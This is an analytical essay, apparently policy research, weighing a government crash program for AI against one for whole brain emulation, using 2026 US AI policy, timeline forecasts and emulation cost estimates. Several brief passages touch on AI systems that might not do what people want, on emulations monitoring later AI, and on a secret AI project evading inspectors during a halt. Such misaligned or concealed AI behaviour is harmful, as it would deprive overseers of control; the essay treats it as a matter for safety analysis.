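AI companies have been harder to direct than DuPont was. In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over contract terms. Basumallik and colleagues also describe a January strategy memo in which Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its makers intend. In June, a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. This attitude resembles Groves's, but it is directed at buying AI that companies have already made.

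The biggest change was in government oversight of models before their release. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let a government institute test major models early. In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. He said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration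 would not disclose details of the arrangement.

The government quickly acquired real power to delay or block products that private companies have made. That power is closer to what Congress created after World War II than to the Manhattan Project. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear materials and secrets under a civilian commission after the Army had already built the first bomb.

The administration publicly favors cooperation with AI companies. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that, on the same day, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump said that company leaders had signed a voluntary accord,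 which the Associated Press described as self-policing.

Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which is a task force rather than an organization like Groves's. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to an AP story carried by ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its job is to coordinate federal work on AI and to consult companies, consumers and religious organizations, among others. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) adds that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission will help lead it, and that it has 120 days, or until about February 1, 2027, to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Since the government is still working out its responsibilities, it hasn't started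 a crash program, at least not publicly.

The administration's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says that the country is in a race and intends to win. It lists the Genesis Mission, AI education in schools, a student competition and a pledge by companies to support AI education.

### Which parts of the Manhattan Project any of them has

| Feature of the original | Commission's proposal | Genesis Mission | Leading AI companies |
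|---|---|---|---|
| One clear product | AGI, loosely defined | No, many separate problems | AGI for some, along with products to sell now |
| Money on demand | Multiyear contracts | No, annual appropriations | Yes, while investors and customers keep paying |
| One commander | Not specified | The energy secretary, under White House guidance | One in each company, none overall |
| Parallel paths | Not specified | Discouraged between agencies | Yes, through competition |
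| First claim on materials | Yes, the DX rating | No | No, they have to outbid others |
| Government owns the result | Not specified | Partly | No |

The companies look most like a crash program, although nobody planned it that way. Several are building similar models at enormous cost, and each would rather waste money than finish second. The United States is therefore paying for parallel paths without anyone in Groves's role to compare them, move people between them or combine their best parts. It also has no way to stop when the original reason for hurrying goes away, a problem the Manhattan Project didn't handle well either.

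The commission's proposal would have added a priority rating and a customer with a lot of money. It probably would not have made AGI arrive much sooner, since investors were already supplying the money. Control and security were stronger reasons for a government project, but the commission barely discussed them.

The government could be running a secret program through classified contracts with AI companies. But a project on the scale that Epoch AI described would need most of the country's best AI chips, and the companies are visibly using those themselves.

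### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (September 2026), the nuclear policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are pushing AI policy in the wrong direction. She writes that they are now everywhere in government and cites Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She examines what the analogy gets wrong about command, safety and the Manhattan Project itself, and wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

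Gibbons still thinks the analogy is useful for showing how much power a few individuals have. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a bomb does its damage when someone in authority orders its use, while a released model does damage when some of its many users misuse it, for example to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

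Groves's job was finished when the bombs worked, and the Army kept them locked up. With AI, many of the hardest decisions come after the model works, when someone has to choose who may use it and for what. A Manhattan Project for AI organized around finishing first would help little with those decisions.

AI also differs from the bomb in how researchers can check its safety. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues understood the reactions involved well enough to calculate that it would not. AI researchers have no comparable calculation to show that a new model is safe, so they rely on tests that may miss important dangers.

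The best reply to Gibbons starts from her own worry about individuals with too much power. If a model is dangerous enough to compare with a nuclear weapon, the head of a company shouldn't decide when to release it. The Manhattan Project put the most dangerous technology of its time under government control, and Congress later transferred that control to a civilian commission. People who use the comparison may exaggerate the race, but they are right that the government should take the technology seriously, guard it properly and answer to voters for what happens.

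That is a good argument for public control, but it gives little reason for a crash program. The government can demand testing, better security and a say over releases without trying to build AGI first, and in 2026 it began doing some of this. Moving the decision from a company to the White House could also leave it with one person, as with nuclear weapons, an arrangement Gibbons criticizes. She also wants the government to have more time, while a crash program spends money to finish sooner. Waiting would be a serious gamble if China were about to build AGI, but the commission that asked for the race never showed that China was close.

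## Would emulation fit such a program better or worse than AI?

Emulation would fit such a program worse than AI would, at least for now. It resembles the bomb in some ways that AI doesn't, since its goal is easier to state and it needs machinery that no company is building on the necessary scale. But nobody has a proven way to turn a scan into a working emulation, and AI will probably be able to do an emulation's work long before anyone can make one.

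| | Atomic bomb, 1942 | AI, 2026 | Human emulation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish line | A nuclear explosion | Loose for AGI, clearer for automated research | Fairly clear for a copy of one person |
| Known route | Sound theory, untested factories | Methods that keep improving | No proven way to turn a scan into a working model |
| Large physical plant | Reactors and enrichment plants | Data centers, which companies are already building | Thousands of microscopes that nobody has ordered |
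| Private money | None | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year | Very little |
| Useful results along the way | Almost none | Products that people already pay for | Research tools, but no workers until late |
| Time to completion | About three years | One to five years to automate AI research | Two decades or more |

### Where emulation fits better

A copy of one person has to behave as that person would and remember what that person remembered, and a government could specify this to its contractors fairly precisely. The commission that called for a Manhattan Project for AI, by contrast, defined AGI in a way that a system could half meet. AI researchers have since found narrower targets. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses one called a superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company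 would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. So emulation's advantage in having a precise target is smaller than it was when Sandberg and Bostrom pointed it out in 2008.

People disagree about what counts as finishing an emulation, even of a fly. In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to clean itself and then eats. According to the company's home page, *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, the behavior comes from the structure of the brain alone, without machine learning. However, Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) reports that the team used walking controllers that had learned to imitate real flies, and chose by hand how strongly the brain's signals should affect the body.

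*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* lists evidence that should accompany a real upload, such as the pattern of activity a fly's brain uses to track which way its head is pointing. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained it to move the body, according to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. If a worm's wiring can move a fly's body, a video of a walking fly is weak evidence that the fly's own wiring is responsible. Eon is now drafting a standard for how faithful an emulation has to be. A government would want to agree on such a standard before signing large contracts.

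Emulation's need for specialized equipment and facilities gives it a clearer advantage over AI as a fit for such a program. The 2026 forum memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 fast microscopes. The world makes only a few hundred research microscopes of this general kind each year, so the order would equal several decades of output. Technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks and swell each one to about four liters. Around 6,500 blocks would be in preparation at any time, in racks filling 10 to 20 rooms. The microscopes would produce about 10²¹ bytes of images. Storing them for a year could cost $2.4 billion at ordinary cloud prices, even after hundredfold compression.

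No company needs all this for anything else, so a government would have to create the industry, as Groves did for enriched uranium. The equivalent for AI is a data center, and companies are already building enormous ones.

Government money would also make more difference to emulation than to AI. Putting $10 billion a year into AI would add a few percent to what companies spend. Funding specifically for emulation is, by the memo's guess, in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so the same $10 billion would multiply it several hundredfold. This is a good argument for public funding, but not for $10 billion a year, because the field has fewer than 500 specialists and couldn't use that much well. The field also lacks investors partly because they expect any profit to be decades away.

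### Where AI fits better

AI developers have methods that they can keep improving. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd predicted that four sources of progress would all keep working through 2028: training larger models on more data, training them further on tasks with scored results, letting them think longer about each answer, and building software that lets them act as agents. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that all four have kept working so far. No theory predicts exactly what the next model will be able to do, but developers can build it and find out within months.

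Emulation has no comparable record, though Eon Systems thinks it is close to one. *Upload the Human*, another version of the company's home page, says that Eon's AI can predict neurons' firing from anatomy with 70 percent accuracy, and that getting from there to a good emulation is "a data problem, not a science problem." If that were true, emulation would be an excellent candidate for a crash program, since money can buy data. But the page doesn't explain what the 70 percent measures, and Eon's technical account of the fly is much more cautious, saying that the results don't prove structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

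AI also pays for itself along the way, because companies can sell models that are far from finished. A partly successful emulation program would mostly produce tools for scientists. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons suggests that researchers could run some experiments on digital brains before trying them on living ones, which might save money in mental health research. He also hopes researchers can study how brains solve problems and use the solutions elsewhere.

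Those benefits could be large, but researchers could get many of them from brain maps and models of small animals. A legislature could reasonably fund those and decline to fund a human emulation. The Manhattan Project also had no product to show Congress for most of its duration, but the war justified its funding. An emulation program would have to stay funded for twenty years without a war or a product to justify the expense.

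### AI will probably come first

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, recently estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November 2026 was below 4 percent in even their most aggressive forecast.

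All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their simpler projections for the superhuman researcher give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

They wrote the update in a hurry and warn that it may contain errors. The METR estimate influenced it most, and METR would not have been surprised by a true speedup at Anthropic of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But their dates are fairly close to a leading company's plans. OpenAI reported in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated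 AI researcher by March 2028.

Companies have an interest in sounding optimistic. But when Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, he found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while almost everyone else expected too little progress. His rule of thumb is that what leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months. If OpenAI's goal slips by the same proportion, it will have its automated researcher between March 2028 and March 2031. Even the later date is more than 15 years before the late 2040s, Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation.

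Emulation could come sooner than Schons expects if AI speeds up neuroscience. But AI would have to do the work of excellent neuroscientists to bring human emulation forward from the 2040s to the early 2030s, so AI that capable would still come before emulation.

According to the memo, emulation would probably take about a year or more even after AGI, because the laboratory work can't be rushed. The memo also gives reasons to doubt that a superintelligent AI could find a much faster way to scan a brain. The scan has to show details about 15 nanometers across, throughout 1,200 cubic centimeters of tissue. MRI can image deep inside a living brain, but it shows only details thousands of times larger. The best microscopes for living tissue show finer details than MRI, though still not fine enough, and reach only about a millimeter deep. By its own account, the memo doesn't examine more exotic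 possibilities very thoroughly.

If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI could go from automating AI research to automating all office work in less than a year. The first emulation would then start running when AI already did all office work.

### What would be left for an emulation to do?

At today's prices, an hour of an emulation's work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a professional's, depending on how fast the emulation ran. Writing a 2,000-word document would cost about a million times as much with an emulation as with an AI model. The AI model needs about 3,000 tokens, the word fragments that companies charge for, which cost a few cents by the memo's figures. The emulation would need several hours at $40,000 an hour.

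The 20,000 chips that one emulation needs could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Even if future models need more than 100 chips each, the same hardware could still run around 200 copies. The memo describes these comparisons as rough, and an emulated expert might write a better document than the AI would. But the document would have to be enormously better to justify the price, and cheaper chips wouldn't change the comparison much because AI would run on them too.

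Distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate a larger system, might make emulations cheaper to run. The savings may be large. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10¹⁵ operations a second might be enough to match the brain's performance, hundreds of times fewer than even an efficient emulation would need.

According to the memo, distillation could work fairly well for imitating a person's next few seconds of behavior. But capturing how the person's beliefs and memories would change over years might require running the full emulation for years to produce training data, which would be slow, expensive, and perhaps cruel. And if the small network imitated the person only roughly, it would be hard to justify trusting it more than an ordinary AI model.

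The memo also argues that a copied brain would inherit the brain's inefficiencies. Evolution had to build brains out of cells, and much of the brain serves functions unrelated to abstract thought. AI developers can leave those functions out. This argument seems right for ordinary work, so the case for emulation has to depend on jobs for which people specifically want a human. Supporters of emulation have suggested several.

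### Running trusted people faster

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the host introduces emulation as a way out of an apparent choice between slowing AI down and making safety researchers more productive in order to make advanced AI safe. With emulation, a project could "simply" run the researchers faster. OpenAI had similar hopes at the time for an automated safety researcher, but people might have better reasons to trust a copy of a human than an AI trained on text.

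Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that most participants in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would be a safer way to reach AGI. One reason she considers is that people already know a lot about human psychology, which would help them choose whom to copy and design institutions for the copies. Another is that large numbers of fast emulations could monitor later, less humanlike AI.

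This plan is much harder to believe in now. The emulated safety researchers would have to be running before the AI they were meant to make safe, and on current forecasts they would be many years late. They also wouldn't be very fast, since the memo's estimate of their top speed is about five times that of a living person. Readers of the dialogue disagreed about whether a hundred years of work by today's safety researchers would solve the problem or only produce a plausible but wrong answer. That much work would take twenty years at five times human speed.

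Another reader objected that good answers might not help. People already have one strategy that would certainly work, which is not to build such powerful AI, and they aren't following it. There is no obvious reason they would listen to an emulation.

According to the memo, an emulation might not deserve more trust than an AI. Developers can see more of what happens inside an AI model than anyone can see inside a person, and they can test it far more thoroughly. Nobody knows how a trustworthy person would behave after waking up as software, especially if small errors in the copy left that person in a state like drunkenness.

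This objection is weaker than the one about timing. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, meaning to make it reliably do what people want. One participant in the dialogue pointed out that human minds usually go wrong in ways people recognize. A faithful copy of a careful person could well be safer than a superhuman AI that nobody fully understands, but this would matter only if the copy arrived in time.

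### Eon's case for living alongside superintelligence

Eon's *Upload the Human* claims that a digital human is "aligned by definition". That can't be right as it stands, since plenty of living humans are dangerous. Eon also promises people that, as digital minds, they could upgrade themselves at will. According to the memo, though, making someone much smarter would be a far bigger change than the small chemical ones that already alter people's personalities. Eon would have to show that a person who was safe before the upgrade was still safe afterward, which might be harder than checking an AI model that engineers had designed.

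Emulation's appeal to individuals is that they could join the digital world, think faster and never get sick. The memo's objections about cost hardly weaken that appeal, because people would be paying to go on living and wouldn't have to compete with AI for work. The memo covers only the arrival of AGI and leaves open whether emulation might be valuable later.

But if emulation is valuable mainly in a world that already has superintelligence, a government has little reason to hurry. It could wait and let AI do the research at a fraction of the price. The remaining reason to hurry is that some people will die in the meantime, though preserving their brains might let some of them wait too. Aurelia Song, one of Eon's founders, invented a preservation method meant to keep a brain's structure intact until someone can scan it.

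Eon's schedule shows how optimistic its case is. *Upload the Human* lists a price of $7 million for the first human uploads in year two, with each taking four months. The price falls to $600,000 in year four and $100,000 in year six. Eon Systems says it scans one cubic millimeter of mouse brain a month and that the rate is increasing. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimeters, so scanning one in four months would require about 300,000 times the stated rate. Eon would have two years to reach that speed and solve structure-to-function translation.

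### If governments halted AI

The case for a crash program is strongest if the world stops AI development before AI can do everything an emulation could. People who expect fast AI progress take this possibility seriously. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

The memo also treats this as the most promising scenario for emulation, and estimates what money spent now would be worth in it, starting with how much time the money would save. Suppose AGI is five years away. The memo's guesses are that the field will spend $250 million before then, that all of its work will shorten the later wait for emulation by one month, and that an extra $100 million would account for about 30 percent of that reduction. The extra money would then save 0.3 months, or nine days. If AGI is three years away, it would save about a week, and if AGI is twenty years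 away, about three days.

Finishing a week earlier matters only if the halt would have collapsed during that week. If the halt has the same chance of collapsing every month, the extra chance of finishing in time is roughly:

gain ≈ h · Δ · e^(−hT)

Here h is the chance each month that the halt collapses, T is how many months emulation would take without the extra money, and Δ is how many months the money saves. The gain is largest when the halt's expected length is about the time emulation takes. The money gains little if the halt is very stable, because h is tiny and the emulation gets finished anyway, or if the halt is so unstable that it collapses long before the emulation is ready.

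The memo sets T at 12 months and Δ at 0.3, which gives a gain of at most 0.9 percentage points. It then does the following:

1. It lowers the gain to 0.3 points, because the timing probably won't be ideal.
2. It puts the chance that governments agree to a halt and that emulations turn out to be useful during it at 1 percent.
3. It assumes that having emulations in time would then cut the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, by 10 percentage points.

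Multiplied together, these figures mean that spending $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million, and spending $1 billion would reduce it by only about five in a million.

These inputs are all guesses, and T matters most for a crash program. Emulation could take 12 months only if AI that can do most of the science already exists and governments let scientists use it for brain research. If governments halted AI earlier, human scientists would have to do more of the work, and the wait would be closer to Schons's two decades. Money spent on early research would then be worth much more.

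Suppose that a halt has a 50 percent chance of lasting ten years, and so a 25 percent chance of lasting twenty. A crash program that cut the wait for emulation from twenty years to ten would then raise the chance of finishing before the halt ended from 25 percent to 50 percent. That could be worth a great deal of money, but nobody knows whether any budget could halve the wait, because progress depends on finding out what a scan has to measure. A government that expected such a halt would do best to start with the experiments on small brains, which would help show whether a crash program could work.

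### Would brain-inspired AI come first?

Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that a push for emulation might instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any person. Researchers might learn enough about how the brain works to build such an AI. It could be very capable without having human motives. Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser raised the same concern in their report on a 2011 workshop.

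*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that if a partial understanding of the brain is powerful, AI companies will probably take and use it, and if it isn't, researchers haven't come very far toward emulation.

This argument treats all knowledge about the brain alike. In an online discussion of the 2011 workshop, *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, one participant guessed that much emulation research would contribute little to neuromorphic AI. Better microscopes and tissue chemistry seem to be examples, as does the MICrONS map so far.

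The rules of plasticity are more likely to cause trouble, because AI developers could use them to understand how a brain learns so much from so little experience. But an emulation needs those rules to be useful for more than short tasks. A program that aimed for a frozen emulation, which can't learn, would be the safest in this respect, but it would produce the least useful kind of emulation.

Recordings of brain activity might contribute to AI more directly. The host of the davidad dialogue suggested training a large AI model to predict neural activity instead of text. Lisa Thiergart worried that this could produce a powerful system that wasn't necessarily aligned, because it might match human brains on the training data but behave quite differently elsewhere. She and davidad were already seeking money for a related experiment to test whether brain data could make a language model better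 at predicting text and closer to human preferences.

The recent history of AI suggests that leaks like these would do little to speed it up. The memo lists 20 major advances in deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. By its count, only two owe much to neuroscience: the neural network, from 1958, and a design for recognizing images, from 1989. Five others have a weak connection to it, and the remaining 13 have none. Those 13 include the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models.

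The memo's average estimate is that neuroscience contributes about 3 percent of current AI progress, though its most likely figure is zero. $100 million is about 7 percent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience, so by the memo's calculation, spending that much on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by less than a day.

A crash program would be much bigger, however. Multiplying the estimate by 100 gives about 80 days for a $10 billion program. The true figure is probably lower, because the first billion would pay for the most promising work. The memo also covers the case where AI progress stalls and neuroscience supplies the missing idea. If there were a 20 percent chance per decade of a discovery that advanced AI by five years, AI would progress about 10 percent faster on average. The memo describes that as generous.

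Spillover is currently a weak reason to avoid emulation research. AI companies are moving quickly without help from neuroscience, and they would probably find other ways to get similar results before a crash program learned the rules of plasticity. The danger would be greater during a halt in AI development, because AI companies would no longer be making the same discoveries by other means, and a secret AI project might be able to use a new learning rule without the huge data centers that inspectors would be looking for. A government that started a crash program during a halt would have to decide which results to keep secret, even though the field depends on laboratories sharing their data.
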